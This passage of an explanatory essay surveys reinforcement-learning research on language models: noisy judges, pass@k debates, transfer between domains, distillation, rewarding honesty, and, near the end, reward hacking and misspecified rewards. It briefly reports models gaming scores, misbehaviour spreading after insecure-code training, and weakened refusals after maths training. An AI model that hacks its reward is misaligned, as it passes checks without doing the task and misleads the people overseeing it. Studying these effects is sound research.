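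When problems have become too easy, developers can join them into harder ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining two problems so that the learner needs the answer to one to solve the other. If a model solves each problem independently with probability 0.95, it solves the pair with probability 0.90, and the share of useful groups rises from 34 to 56 per cent. A four-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs solved 69 per cent of three-part problems, compared with 40 per cent for one trained on the original problems. For 30-billion-parameter models, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent.

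### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict with probability q, whether the work is good or bad. Good work then earns a reward with probability q and bad work with probability 1 − q. The advantage of doing good work is the difference:

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

This edge is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for a judge who guesses. When q is 0.73, the rate at which OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another, the edge is 0.46. If q is below 0.5, the edge is negative and the judge teaches the learner to do bad work.

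A teacher whose judgements are right with probability q needs roughly 1/(2q − 1)² times as many of them as with a perfect check. That is about five times as many when q is 0.73, and a hundred times as many when it is 0.55. The factor is squared because mistakes push the learner in random directions, and the average of n random pushes shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A majority vote of three judges, each with a q of 0.73, is right 82 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent.

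The next table combines the success rate with the judge's accuracy for three kinds of task. The values of p and q are invented for illustration, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Task | Success rate p | Judge's accuracy q | Groups of eight with mixed verdicts | Good work among rewarded attempts | Good work among unrewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 0% |
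| Short essays | 0.50 | 0.73 | 99% | 73% | 27% |
| Long research arguments | 0.05 | 0.55 | 99% | 6% | 4% |

The essays are teachable, although they need more judgements than the arithmetic. On the research arguments, the model would keep changing without getting much better. The judge is so poor there that a rewarded argument is hardly more likely to be good than an unrewarded one, so the differences in score are almost entirely noise. Nearly every group contains both rewarded and unrewarded attempts, whereas a perfect judge would give mixed verdicts to only 34 per cent of the groups.

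A more accurate judge would help a great deal. If its accuracy were 0.90, 32 per cent of the research arguments it rewarded would be good, compared with under 1 per cent of those it did not reward.

### New ability or more reliable ability

If reward strengthens only what the learner already does, it isn't obvious that reward can ever add an ability. Researchers often study this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. For a single problem with success rate p, the chance of this is:

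pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an untrained model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt. After training, its chance is 90 per cent on half the problems and zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 2 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model solves about 99 per cent of the problems at least once, while the trained model solves only 50 per cent. Training has made the model far more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

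Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more often, without adding new ones. They tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, the share of training problems a model solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher before reinforcement learning than after it when given 128 attempts at each problem. The trained models solved almost no AIME problems that the untrained ones could not, and the untrained model already gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions. Training a model to imitate a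 stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 23 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts. Wen and colleagues had another AI model check the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model did better than its untrained version for every k up to 1,024.

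Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to 25 school arithmetic problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck. But their hand-checked samples were small, and the reliability of the other result depends on how well an AI model can judge reasoning.

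Wen and colleagues also explain how a program that checks only the final answer can improve a learner's reasoning. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the probability that faulty reasoning does. Sound reasoning then earns a reward more often, by a margin of α − β. This is like the margin of 2q − 1 for a judge of reasoning who is right with probability q, because checking the final answer is an imperfect way to judge the steps before it. If α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the margin is 0.6, the same as for a judge who is right 80 per cent of the time.

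In 2025, the developers of ProRL, a project at the chip company NVIDIA, argued that earlier experiments had been too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for much longer and on several kinds of task. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked at NVIDIA, gave ProRL's models and the starting model at least 1,000 attempts at each of about 3,400 problems. The second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

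Results varied widely between tasks. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL succeeded 96 per cent of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the starting model, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every puzzle. On a few other puzzles, ProRL kept its lead at every number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28 per cent on one attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 per cent and the starting model 40 per cent. Longer training evidently added some abilities, but it reduced the total number of problems the model could solve when given many attempts.

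Chen and colleagues argue that those losses come from too much practice on problems the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the model's success rate on that problem is probably around 1/8, which makes it practically certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on the problem can't noticeably improve its pass@256, but it keeps making the model's answers more alike. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, their model's pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

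Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on the problems the model had not yet solved. The trained model's pass@256 matched or exceeded the untrained model's on all four tests, though by at most 0.4 points on three of them. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME papers, it rose from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a gain of three problems. The trained model could also solve some problems that the untrained model had missed in all 256 attempts. The untrained model may already have been able to solve some of these, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60 per cent chance of missing it 256 times in a row.

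*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) studied 13 saved versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. Between the first and last versions, pass@1 on school arithmetic rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. The increase in pass@256 amounts to about three problems out of 128, too few to show that the model had gained new abilities. The researchers also planted errors in the model's working and trained simple detectors to spot them from its internal activity. The detectors worked about equally well on every version, so training had apparently not changed how the model represents such errors.

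Artificial tasks offer a cleaner test because researchers can control what the model has practised. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement, models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with shapes they had not practised. In *Select and Improve* (2026), which used another task, a model that had imitated solutions to problems with two linked parts learned through reinforcement to solve problems with three to five. A model that knew the separate steps but had never seen them joined did not improve. The paper notes that this conflicts with an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025), in which reinforcement taught a model to combine skills it had learned separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on separate mathematical skills,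 but scores mostly stayed close to zero on problems that required a new strategy.

Part of the dispute depends on what counts as an ability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in the strictest sense training can never add an answer that the model could not already produce. It is more useful to ask how many attempts the model needs to produce the answer. Somebody who asks only once will see a large new ability in a model whose success rate has risen from 12 to 96 per cent. The untrained model's 2,048 attempts are useful only if there is a way to identify the right one.

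Greater reliability on short tasks can also make long ones possible. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and every step must be right. A learner that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts, so it almost never earns a reward. If practice on the steps raises its reliability to 0.95, it succeeds about 36 per cent of the time. Reinforcement could then teach the whole task, even though the learner has not learned a new kind of step. The learner may still need practice joining the steps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, and warned that practising the skills alone may not be enough.

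*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes the current consensus as the view that reinforcement mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do, and may produce new abilities in tasks only just beyond it. The evidence so far fits this view.

### Does AI improve fastest where answers are easy to check?

In 2025 two well-known AI researchers argued that what AI learns to do well depends largely on how easy it is to check. One of them, Jason Wei, observed in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, may take a long time to solve but only a moment to check. The blogger NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, summarises Wei's law as the claim that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five things that make checking easy: an objective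 answer, a quick check, the ability to check many answers at once, little noise, and a score that ranks answers by quality. Low noise corresponds to a high q. A graded score helps when every attempt fails, because some failures still score better than others.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar claim in November 2025. In a passage that Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says AI can learn a task well if it can practise it, which means it must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each. In a longer version that MarketNews reposted, he says this explains why AI progresses quickly in mathematics and programming but lags in creative and strategic work.

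Mathematics fits the claim well, since R1-Zero improved greatly at it when trained with automatic checks. But comparing mathematics with essay writing can't show that the checks caused the difference, because the two domains also differ in other ways. The internet is full of worked solutions to mathematics problems, and Mao and colleagues showed how much the benefit of correct rewards depends on pretraining. Developers also put more effort into training where answers are easy to check. Automatic checks make progress easier to measure too, while an improvement in essays may go unnoticed if judges disagree about them.

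Experiments that change only the reward provide better evidence of cause. In one such experiment, Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on new arithmetic problems with correct, random and wrong rewards, which correspond to edges of 1, 0 and −1. Only the correct rewards brought reliable improvement, so the accuracy of the reward caused the difference, at least for that model and that kind of problem.

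However, a mechanical check is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to learn a task. Language models learned to write fluently in many languages by predicting text, with no program to check whether their sentences were good. Karpathy allows for this, saying that a model may pick up uncheckable skills through imitation or generalisation. The problems in *OMEGA* had checkable answers, yet reinforcement hardly helped the tested models when they needed a new strategy, as one would expect when the success rate is close to zero.

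Open-ended research only partly meets Karpathy's conditions. According to NOTA6's summary of Wei, a scientist can propose a hypothesis easily and then need years to test it. A learner can't make thousands of such attempts, and expert reviewers may disagree about the result. But research also includes programming and calculation, which a computer can check, and some proofs can be translated into a formal language for a program to verify. If the claim is right, progress should be faster in these parts than in choosing a good question. Even if that happens, missing checks may not be the only cause. Each attempt at choosing a question takes a long time to show results, and researchers seldom write down how they chose one, so pretraining data contains fewer examples.

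### Teaching without a mechanical check

Preparation can make some tasks easier to check. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a program. Where no such preparation is possible, the teacher depends on judgement. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assumed that for many of the tasks that matter, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They acknowledged that this fails for yes-or-no questions, because a judge who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether "yes" is right. Judging is usually easier if the learner also has to explain its answer.

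A more basic reason judging can be harder than doing is that the judge has to handle every case, while the person doing the task can choose a simple one. A programmer can easily write a program that stops, but no general method can tell whether any given program will stop.

Human judgement has successfully trained models on tasks that can't be checked mechanically. InstructGPT is one example, and *Our approach to alignment research* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that it took about 20,000 hours of human feedback. It also warns that the method depends on people evaluating the work accurately, which becomes difficult when the task is to find every flaw in a large program or a scientific paper.

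OpenAI's main response was to train models to help the judges. One model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, and people who read them found 50 per cent more flaws on average. The criticisms also helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. Suppose a judge approves all sound summaries and, without help, notices the flaw in 40 per cent of bad ones. Bad summaries are then rewarded 60 per cent of the time, so sound summaries have an edge of 0.4 over them. If help raises the detection rate to 60 per cent, the edge rises to 0.6, and the teacher needs fewer than half as many judgements. But OpenAI measured how many flaws people found, which doesn't show how much a model would improve by learning from them. It also warned that help from AI could amplify the helper's own biases.

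Rubrics have produced measured gains in the trained model. They help because a narrow question, such as whether an answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, is easier to judge than overall quality, and because partial marks can distinguish between eight attempts even when none fully succeeds. The chest-pain rubric described earlier, for example, allows seven different scores. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues reported their gain on medical questions, for which experts can list much of what a good answer needs. Their test also used written criteria, so it may not show whether the answers improved in ways the criteria didn't cover.

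In Lee, Phatale and colleagues' experiment with summaries, AI judges did almost as well as people. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) instead proposes that models learn to reason from expert demonstrations. This avoids the need for a mechanical check, but it requires experts who have already done similar work well.

These successes were measured on summaries, medical answers and everyday requests, which a person can usually read and assess in minutes. They provide little evidence about how accurately people or AI models can judge a long research argument, where a judge may have to repeat much of the research to find a mistake.

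## How far competence spreads beyond the rewarded tasks

A teacher who can't judge long research arguments might reward a model for solving mathematics problems and hope that its research improves as well. Such an improvement would be an example of transfer, a gain or loss in ability on tasks the learner did not train on. Schools had a similar hope for centuries when they taught Latin and geometry to strengthen the mind in general, and by 1901 psychologists were testing whether this worked.

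### Shared elements and learning to learn

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901), Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, then estimate the areas of other shapes and sizes. In another experiment, people practised picking out words that contained certain letters, then searched for words with different letters. In both experiments, people improved at what they had practised but usually gained much less on the other tasks.

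Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only so far as the two share particular elements, such as a method or a habit, and not just because people call both "observation" or "judgement".

Harry Harlow's *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949) showed that rhesus monkeys became better at solving new problems of a kind they had practised, which he called learning to learn. Harlow gave the monkeys more than 300 problems, each with a new pair of objects. Within each problem, food was always under the same object, whichever side it stood on. The monkeys needed many attempts to master the early problems, but by the end they chose correctly on the second attempt about 97 per cent of the time. The first attempt at a new pair had to be a guess, but its result showed which object had the food. The monkeys had learned to stay with their first choice if it had food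 under it and to switch if it had none.

The two results are compatible. All of Harlow's problems had the same solution rule, which is the kind of shared element Thorndike and Woodworth had in mind. The rule would probably not have helped a monkey much with a puzzle box. For a language model, it is harder to tell in advance which elements two tasks share, so researchers reward a model in one domain and test it in others.

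### Which domains gain from training elsewhere

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems from six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and a task they call simulation, in which the model predicts a program's output, or works out its input, without running it. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems from a single domain and tested each copy on all six. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training came from another domain, but performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model trained on them directly.

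The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on all six domains and compared it with three models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, mainly on mathematics and science. On zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house, given a set of clues, their model scored 39.4 per cent, while none of the others scored more than 1 per cent.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the model had seen so much mathematics, programming and science in pretraining that rewards in almost any domain could bring these skills out. They didn't measure what the pretraining text contained, but the explanation fits the experiments in which random rewards improved arithmetic. It also fits their finding that training in other domains readily improved results on easier tests of school-level mathematics and short programs, but helped much less on the harder AIME competition.

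Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar division with a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and 5,000 problems from each of four domains. Training in any of the four raised its score on MATH-500 by 18 to 26 percentage points. Practising knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some speakers always lie and the others always tell the truth, raised its score on those puzzles by 77 points, but practising anything else raised it by only 4 to 13.

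Some of these gains probably have little to do with reasoning. GPQA, a science test, has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. Yang and colleagues' model started at about 10 per cent, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read. Mathematics training raised the score to 19.6 per cent, which is still worse than guessing and so isn't evidence that the model learned any science.

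The same problem affects a result in Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), *Can One Domain Help Others?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, and its score on zebra puzzles rose from 0.3 to about 21 per cent. But training it on programming instead raised the score to 31 per cent, and a version its developers had already taught to follow instructions scored 31.5 per cent with no further training. Mathematics training slightly lowered that version's score. The original model had probably been failing mostly because of how it laid out its answers.

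Knights-and-knaves puzzles provide better evidence that mathematics and logic share a skill. After mathematics training, the instruction-following version's score on them rose from 10 to 25 per cent.

### Mathematics, programming and knowledge

Mathematics and programming both require exact steps in the right order, so practice in either might help the other. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a small model that had already learned to write out its reasoning. Each copy practised 40,000 problems in one area, either mathematics, programming or subjects that depend heavily on knowledge. The copy trained on mathematics also improved at programming. Transfer from programming to mathematics was weaker and less consistent.

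Both kinds of training lowered scores on questions about medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Oddly, the copy trained on knowledge improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge-heavy reasoning includes the more orderly reasoning that mathematics needs, but has no common pattern of its own. A simpler reading is that "knowledge" covers several domains. Legal and medical questions draw on different facts, and practice with a mixture of subjects may share few elements with either.

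The researchers also compared 18 published models with the models they were built from. On average, reinforcement learning raised scores in the trained domains by 2.9 points and lowered them elsewhere by 3.2, but results varied widely between models. Absolute Zero Reasoner, a seven-billion-parameter model, gained 30 points at programming and lost 23 elsewhere, while a related 14-billion-parameter model gained about 25 points both at programming and elsewhere.

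Hu and colleagues' controlled experiments gave steadier results. After mathematics training, their small model gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, while a Llama model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. In both cases, the gap between mathematics and other areas was about five points, having widened during training before levelling off.

Li, Pan and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion about mathematics and programming. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, competition-style questions and the number game Countdown, and its average programming score fell. The table shows the scores on two tests that ask for short Python programs.

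| Further training | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 64.8 |
| Competition-style mathematics | 82.0 | 39.2 |
| Countdown | 23.8 | 35.4 |

Training on competition mathematics lowered the model's MBPP score but raised its HumanEval score by 12 points. The researchers showed the model three worked examples before each MBPP question and none before HumanEval questions, so the training may have made the model worse at following the layout of the examples without harming its programming. Training on Countdown, a very narrow task, lowered both scores.

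Training on competition mathematics did not help with Countdown either, though both tasks count as mathematics. The model solved about 1 per cent of Countdown problems before this training and almost none afterwards, compared with 77 per cent after practising Countdown itself. As with the people who estimated areas, the fact that two tasks shared a name did not mean that practising one improved the other.

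The difficulty of the problems also matters. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of a model on a broad range of mathematics problems and another mainly on hard ones. The copy trained mainly on hard problems scored higher on AIME, a mathematics test (21.7 against 15.8 per cent), but lower on HumanEval, a programming test (73.1 against 82.3 per cent). So mathematics training may help or hurt programming, depending on which problems the teacher chooses.

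Larger models don't necessarily transfer what they learn more broadly. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics alone. Models of all sizes improved on mathematics problems they had not seen. Performance on programming and science improved only slightly, and the larger models got worse at zebra puzzles.

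| Study | Starting model | Rewarded domains | Gains in other domains | Little gain, or losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | Six, one at a time | Mathematics, programming, science | Logic, simulation, tables |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics, programming or knowledge | Programming from mathematics; mathematics from knowledge | Knowledge |
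| Li, Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Puzzles | Programming, on average |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Four, one at a time | Mathematics; science to some extent | Logic, other puzzles |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 72B | Mathematics | Programming and science, slightly | Zebra puzzles, in larger models |

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, whose pretraining made them unusually likely to improve at mathematics under almost any reward. The finding that mathematics improves whichever tasks are rewarded may therefore not hold for other model families.

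### Forgetting and the order of training

Researchers call it forgetting when training in a new domain damages an earlier skill. Yang and colleagues measured forgetting by training a model in one domain, then in another, and testing it on both. The next table shows the results for mathematics and science.

| Training | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 82.8 | – |
| Science only | – | 38.3 |
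| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |

The last two models practised the same problems in different orders, which made a large difference. Training on mathematics last lowered the science score to about chance and left the model worse at mathematics than if it had never trained on science.

During the second stage, no reward depends on the first domain, so nothing corrects the model if its earlier skill declines. This explains how forgetting can happen, but not why science training left mathematical skill intact while mathematics training ruined scientific skill. A developer who hasn't tested both orders would find it hard to predict which is better.

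Mixing the domains avoids most of the problem, because every stage of training then includes rewards for each of them. When Yang and colleagues trained on mathematics, science and logic one after another, the average score across the three tests was about 69 per cent for the best order and 56 per cent for the worst. Training on a mixture averaged about 72 per cent, although the best order scored higher in mathematics, at 84.0 against 80.4 per cent.

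Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of all six Guru domains matched or beat training on any single domain. The mixture contained as many problems from each domain as the single-domain runs did, so the model trained on six times as many problems in total. Mixing is a good remedy for forgetting, but only for the domains that the developers include.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

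Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. In planning, Qwen's score rose from 54 to 66 per cent while Gemma's fell from 69 to 65. In using software tools, Qwen's score fell from 31 to 23 per cent while Gemma's rose from 43 to 53.

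The problems alone can't have determined what spread to other tasks. Differences in model family may not be the only other cause, since the Qwen model came straight from pretraining, while Gemma had already learned to follow instructions. But both models became less accurate at following instructions and scored lower on two tests of refusing harmful requests, although their training had rewarded only correct mathematics.

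The researchers compared Qwen's solutions before and after training, using a language model to group 16 solutions to each of 240 questions by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In one programming problem, the model's 16 solutions used three strategies before training, and all 16 used binary search afterward.

About 13 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in any of the untrained model's 16 solutions. The untrained model may already use some of these strategies, but too rarely for them to appear in such a small sample.

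Cheng, Huang and colleagues represent these changes with a model of two stages. The learner first chooses a strategy z for a problem x, and then uses the strategy to produce an answer y:

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Practice can change either stage. A change in the first stage can affect another domain even if the learner becomes no better or worse at carrying out any strategy. With two strategies and one training problem, the researchers' rule for this effect reduces to:

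new odds = old odds × k^c

The odds refer to choosing one strategy over the other on a problem from another domain. Training has multiplied the odds on the training problem by a factor of k. The exponent c measures how similarly the network represents the two problems. Practice on one has no effect on the other if c is 0, and has its full effect if c is 1.

Suppose a model answers questions either by deriving the answer step by step or by recalling a similar case. Before training, it uses each method half the time in mathematics. Deriving earns more rewards, so its probability rises to 0.9. Its odds have therefore risen from 1 to 9, so k is 9. Take c to be 1. In physics, deriving succeeds 80 per cent of the time and recall 20 per cent. In medicine, the rates are reversed. Training doesn't change these success rates.

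| Domain | Chance of deriving, before | Chance of deriving, after | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.40 | 0.86 | 44 | 71 |
| Medicine | 0.20 | 0.69 | 68 | 38 |

In medicine, for instance, the odds of deriving start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 9 gives 2.25, a probability of 0.69. The model still knows as much medicine as before, but it uses that knowledge in fewer than a third of its answers. If c were 0.5, the odds would only triple, and the medicine score would fall to 54 per cent.

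Training on the same mathematics problems could have the opposite effect on a second model. Suppose this model solves them better by recalling similar problems, so training lowers its odds of deriving an answer from 1 to 1/9. Its score in medicine then rises from 68 to 78 per cent, and its score in physics falls from 44 to 24 per cent. Real models also differ in which strategies work for them. In earlier experiments, telling the models to use Python raised Qwen's mathematics score but lowered Llama's.

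The two-stage model also shows how training can help a learner solve a wider range of problems without teaching it a new strategy. After Qwen was trained only on mathematics, its success rate on a puzzle called BoxNet rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on one attempt, and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024 attempts. A strategy that Qwen had used extremely rarely may simply have become common enough to appear.

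The rule depends on strong simplifications, including the proof's assumption that training leaves the network's internal representation of each problem unchanged. Real training adjusts the whole network. The researchers examined Qwen's strategies but not Gemma's, so they have not shown that a different choice of strategies caused Gemma's opposite results.

The same theory gives a reason why imitation often causes more forgetting than reward. A reward can strengthen any strategy that produces the right answer, including those the model already favoured, whereas imitation strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Gemma to imitate another model's mathematics solutions, its score on a programming test fell from 30.5 to 8.9 per cent. When they trained it with rewards instead, its score stayed at about 31 per cent. But imitation raised Qwen's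 score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 14 to 63 per cent, while rewards raised it to 33 per cent.

### A teacher model that scores every token

In the experiments so far, the learner received one mark for a whole answer. On-policy distillation provides much more detail. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model then works out how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The student's training treats the difference as the token's advantage:

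advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.60, the advantage is log 3, or about +1.10, and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the advantage is about −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. A pass-or-fail check on an answer of 2,000 tokens yields at most one bit, while this method yields one correction per token, or 2,000 in total. Many of these corrections will be close to zero because the two models assign similar probabilities.

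Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* that students learned as much from 25,000 mathematics problems the teacher had failed four times out of four as from 25,000 it had always solved. The teacher's way of working through a problem is useful even when it leads to a wrong result.

How far the effect spread depended on whether the teacher and student came from the same base model. When they did, training on mathematics questions brought the student close to the teacher's level in programming too, and training on programming questions did the same for mathematics. With different base models, the student improved mainly in the domain it practised. One student learned less from a stronger teacher with a different base model than from a weaker teacher that shared its own.

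Li, Kong and colleagues compared the 16 tokens to which teacher and student each gave the highest probability at every step. When the two models shared an origin, these lists overlapped more as training went on. Otherwise the overlap stayed level or shrank. A student that is already similar to its teacher seems to take on the teacher's general way of writing, which affects everything the student writes.

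A student can take on its teacher's weaknesses in the same way. One teacher was good at mathematics but worse than its student at science. The student's science score fell below its starting level, whether it practised on mathematics or science questions. An ordinary reward for correct answers would at least push the student towards correct science when it practised on science questions.

Developers sometimes try to combine specialists by sending mathematics questions to one teacher and science questions to another. Li, Kong and colleagues found that as one teacher's share of the questions grew, the student's scores generally moved towards that teacher's own scores, even in domains assigned to the other teacher. In one case, giving the mathematics specialist a larger share made the student worse at mathematics. The science teacher was also very good at mathematics and, unlike the specialist,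 shared the student's origin.

These results don't establish that scoring each token spreads skill further than scoring whole answers, because the study's main experiments did not compare the two methods directly. The teacher had also already acquired abilities in other domains, so a student that improves at programming after practising mathematics may be learning skills the teacher already had.

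### Do rewarded traits such as honesty spread?

If the effects of practice spread through elements that tasks share, a trait like honesty might spread further than a skill such as solving equations, because admitting uncertainty can be useful in a medical conversation, a legal one or a report on a failed experiment. Researchers already knew that bad behaviour can spread. Models trained to write insecure code, for example, had started to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

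Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tested the hopeful version of this idea at OpenAI. They wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and awareness of one's own limits. In one type, the model had to admit uncertainty about a scientific conclusion instead of overstating it. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another model without it, from the same starting point and with the same amount of computing.

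The model rewarded for these traits did better than the other on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered deception, cheating, harmful advice, health and other topics. If the trait material had made no difference, we would expect each model to do better on about half. But the evaluations aren't 53 independent pieces of evidence, because a more truthful model will tend to do better on several tests of deception at once.

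The training material in this experiment covered many domains, including health, science, law and business, so a good result in any of them doesn't show much spread. Two narrower experiments are more informative. When the researchers trained the model without any health or science conversations, it still improved on health tests that doctors had helped to write. When they trained it only on health conversations, it improved on tests for deception, cheating and other bad behaviour outside health.

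This is wider transfer than most of the mathematics experiments found. It may be easier to achieve because the model only has to apply a behaviour it can already produce, such as saying that it isn't sure, whereas a model that has never learned to solve a zebra puzzle has much more to learn. Health conversations also contain many situations that occur elsewhere, including worried users, incomplete facts and pressure to give a definite answer.

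Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the effect by telling both models to play characters who give bad medical advice. This lowered the trait-trained model's scores less than the other model's. The trait-trained model remained just as responsive to prompts asking for helpful answers, so it had not become harder to steer in general.

In a harsher test, they trained models on inaccurate and harmful medical advice. This affected the trait-trained model slightly less on health questions and much less on other questions. But here the researchers compared it with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning, without any rewards for honesty, might have provided some or all of the protection. They acknowledge that separating the effects of the two kinds of training would require further experiments.

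## When the judgements reward the wrong thing

Rewarding a model for honesty can improve its behaviour in conversations that nobody judged. If a teacher rewards dishonesty by mistake, that may spread too. Such mistakes are common because teachers reward what they can measure, which is seldom exactly what they want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives examples such as using user ratings to stand in for helpful conversation and passing tests to stand in for working code.

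A reward is misspecified if it scores some unwanted behaviour higher than the behaviour the teacher wanted. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task as intended. A misspecified reward may do no harm for a long time if no learner finds the flaw.

Suppose a chef with a dull sense of taste trains an apprentice by judging each sauce the apprentice makes. The chef likes a sauce better with every pinch of salt, while diners like it better up to three pinches and worse after that. If the early sauces contain three pinches or fewer, the chef and the diners rank them in the same order, and anyone who compared their rankings would conclude that the chef is an excellent judge. But because the chef prefers saltier sauces, the apprentice learns to add more salt, and soon the sauces contain five pinches, then eight. The chef judges as before, but the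 training has moved the sauces into a range where the chef and the diners disagree.

True quality falls when something that raises the score also makes the work worse. Random mistakes alone would not cause this. If the chef's verdict were the diners' enjoyment plus random error, the best-scoring of many sauces would still be better than average, though by less than its score suggests.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues called a pair of rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. They proved that almost no pairs are unhackable when the learner can use any policy. The exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which at least one reward treats every policy as equally good. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two rewards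 use different weights, some change in those frequencies will usually raise one sum and lower the other. A teacher therefore can't assume that an imperfect score is safe for every possible policy, and has to consider which policies the learner is likely to find.

### The boat and the hand

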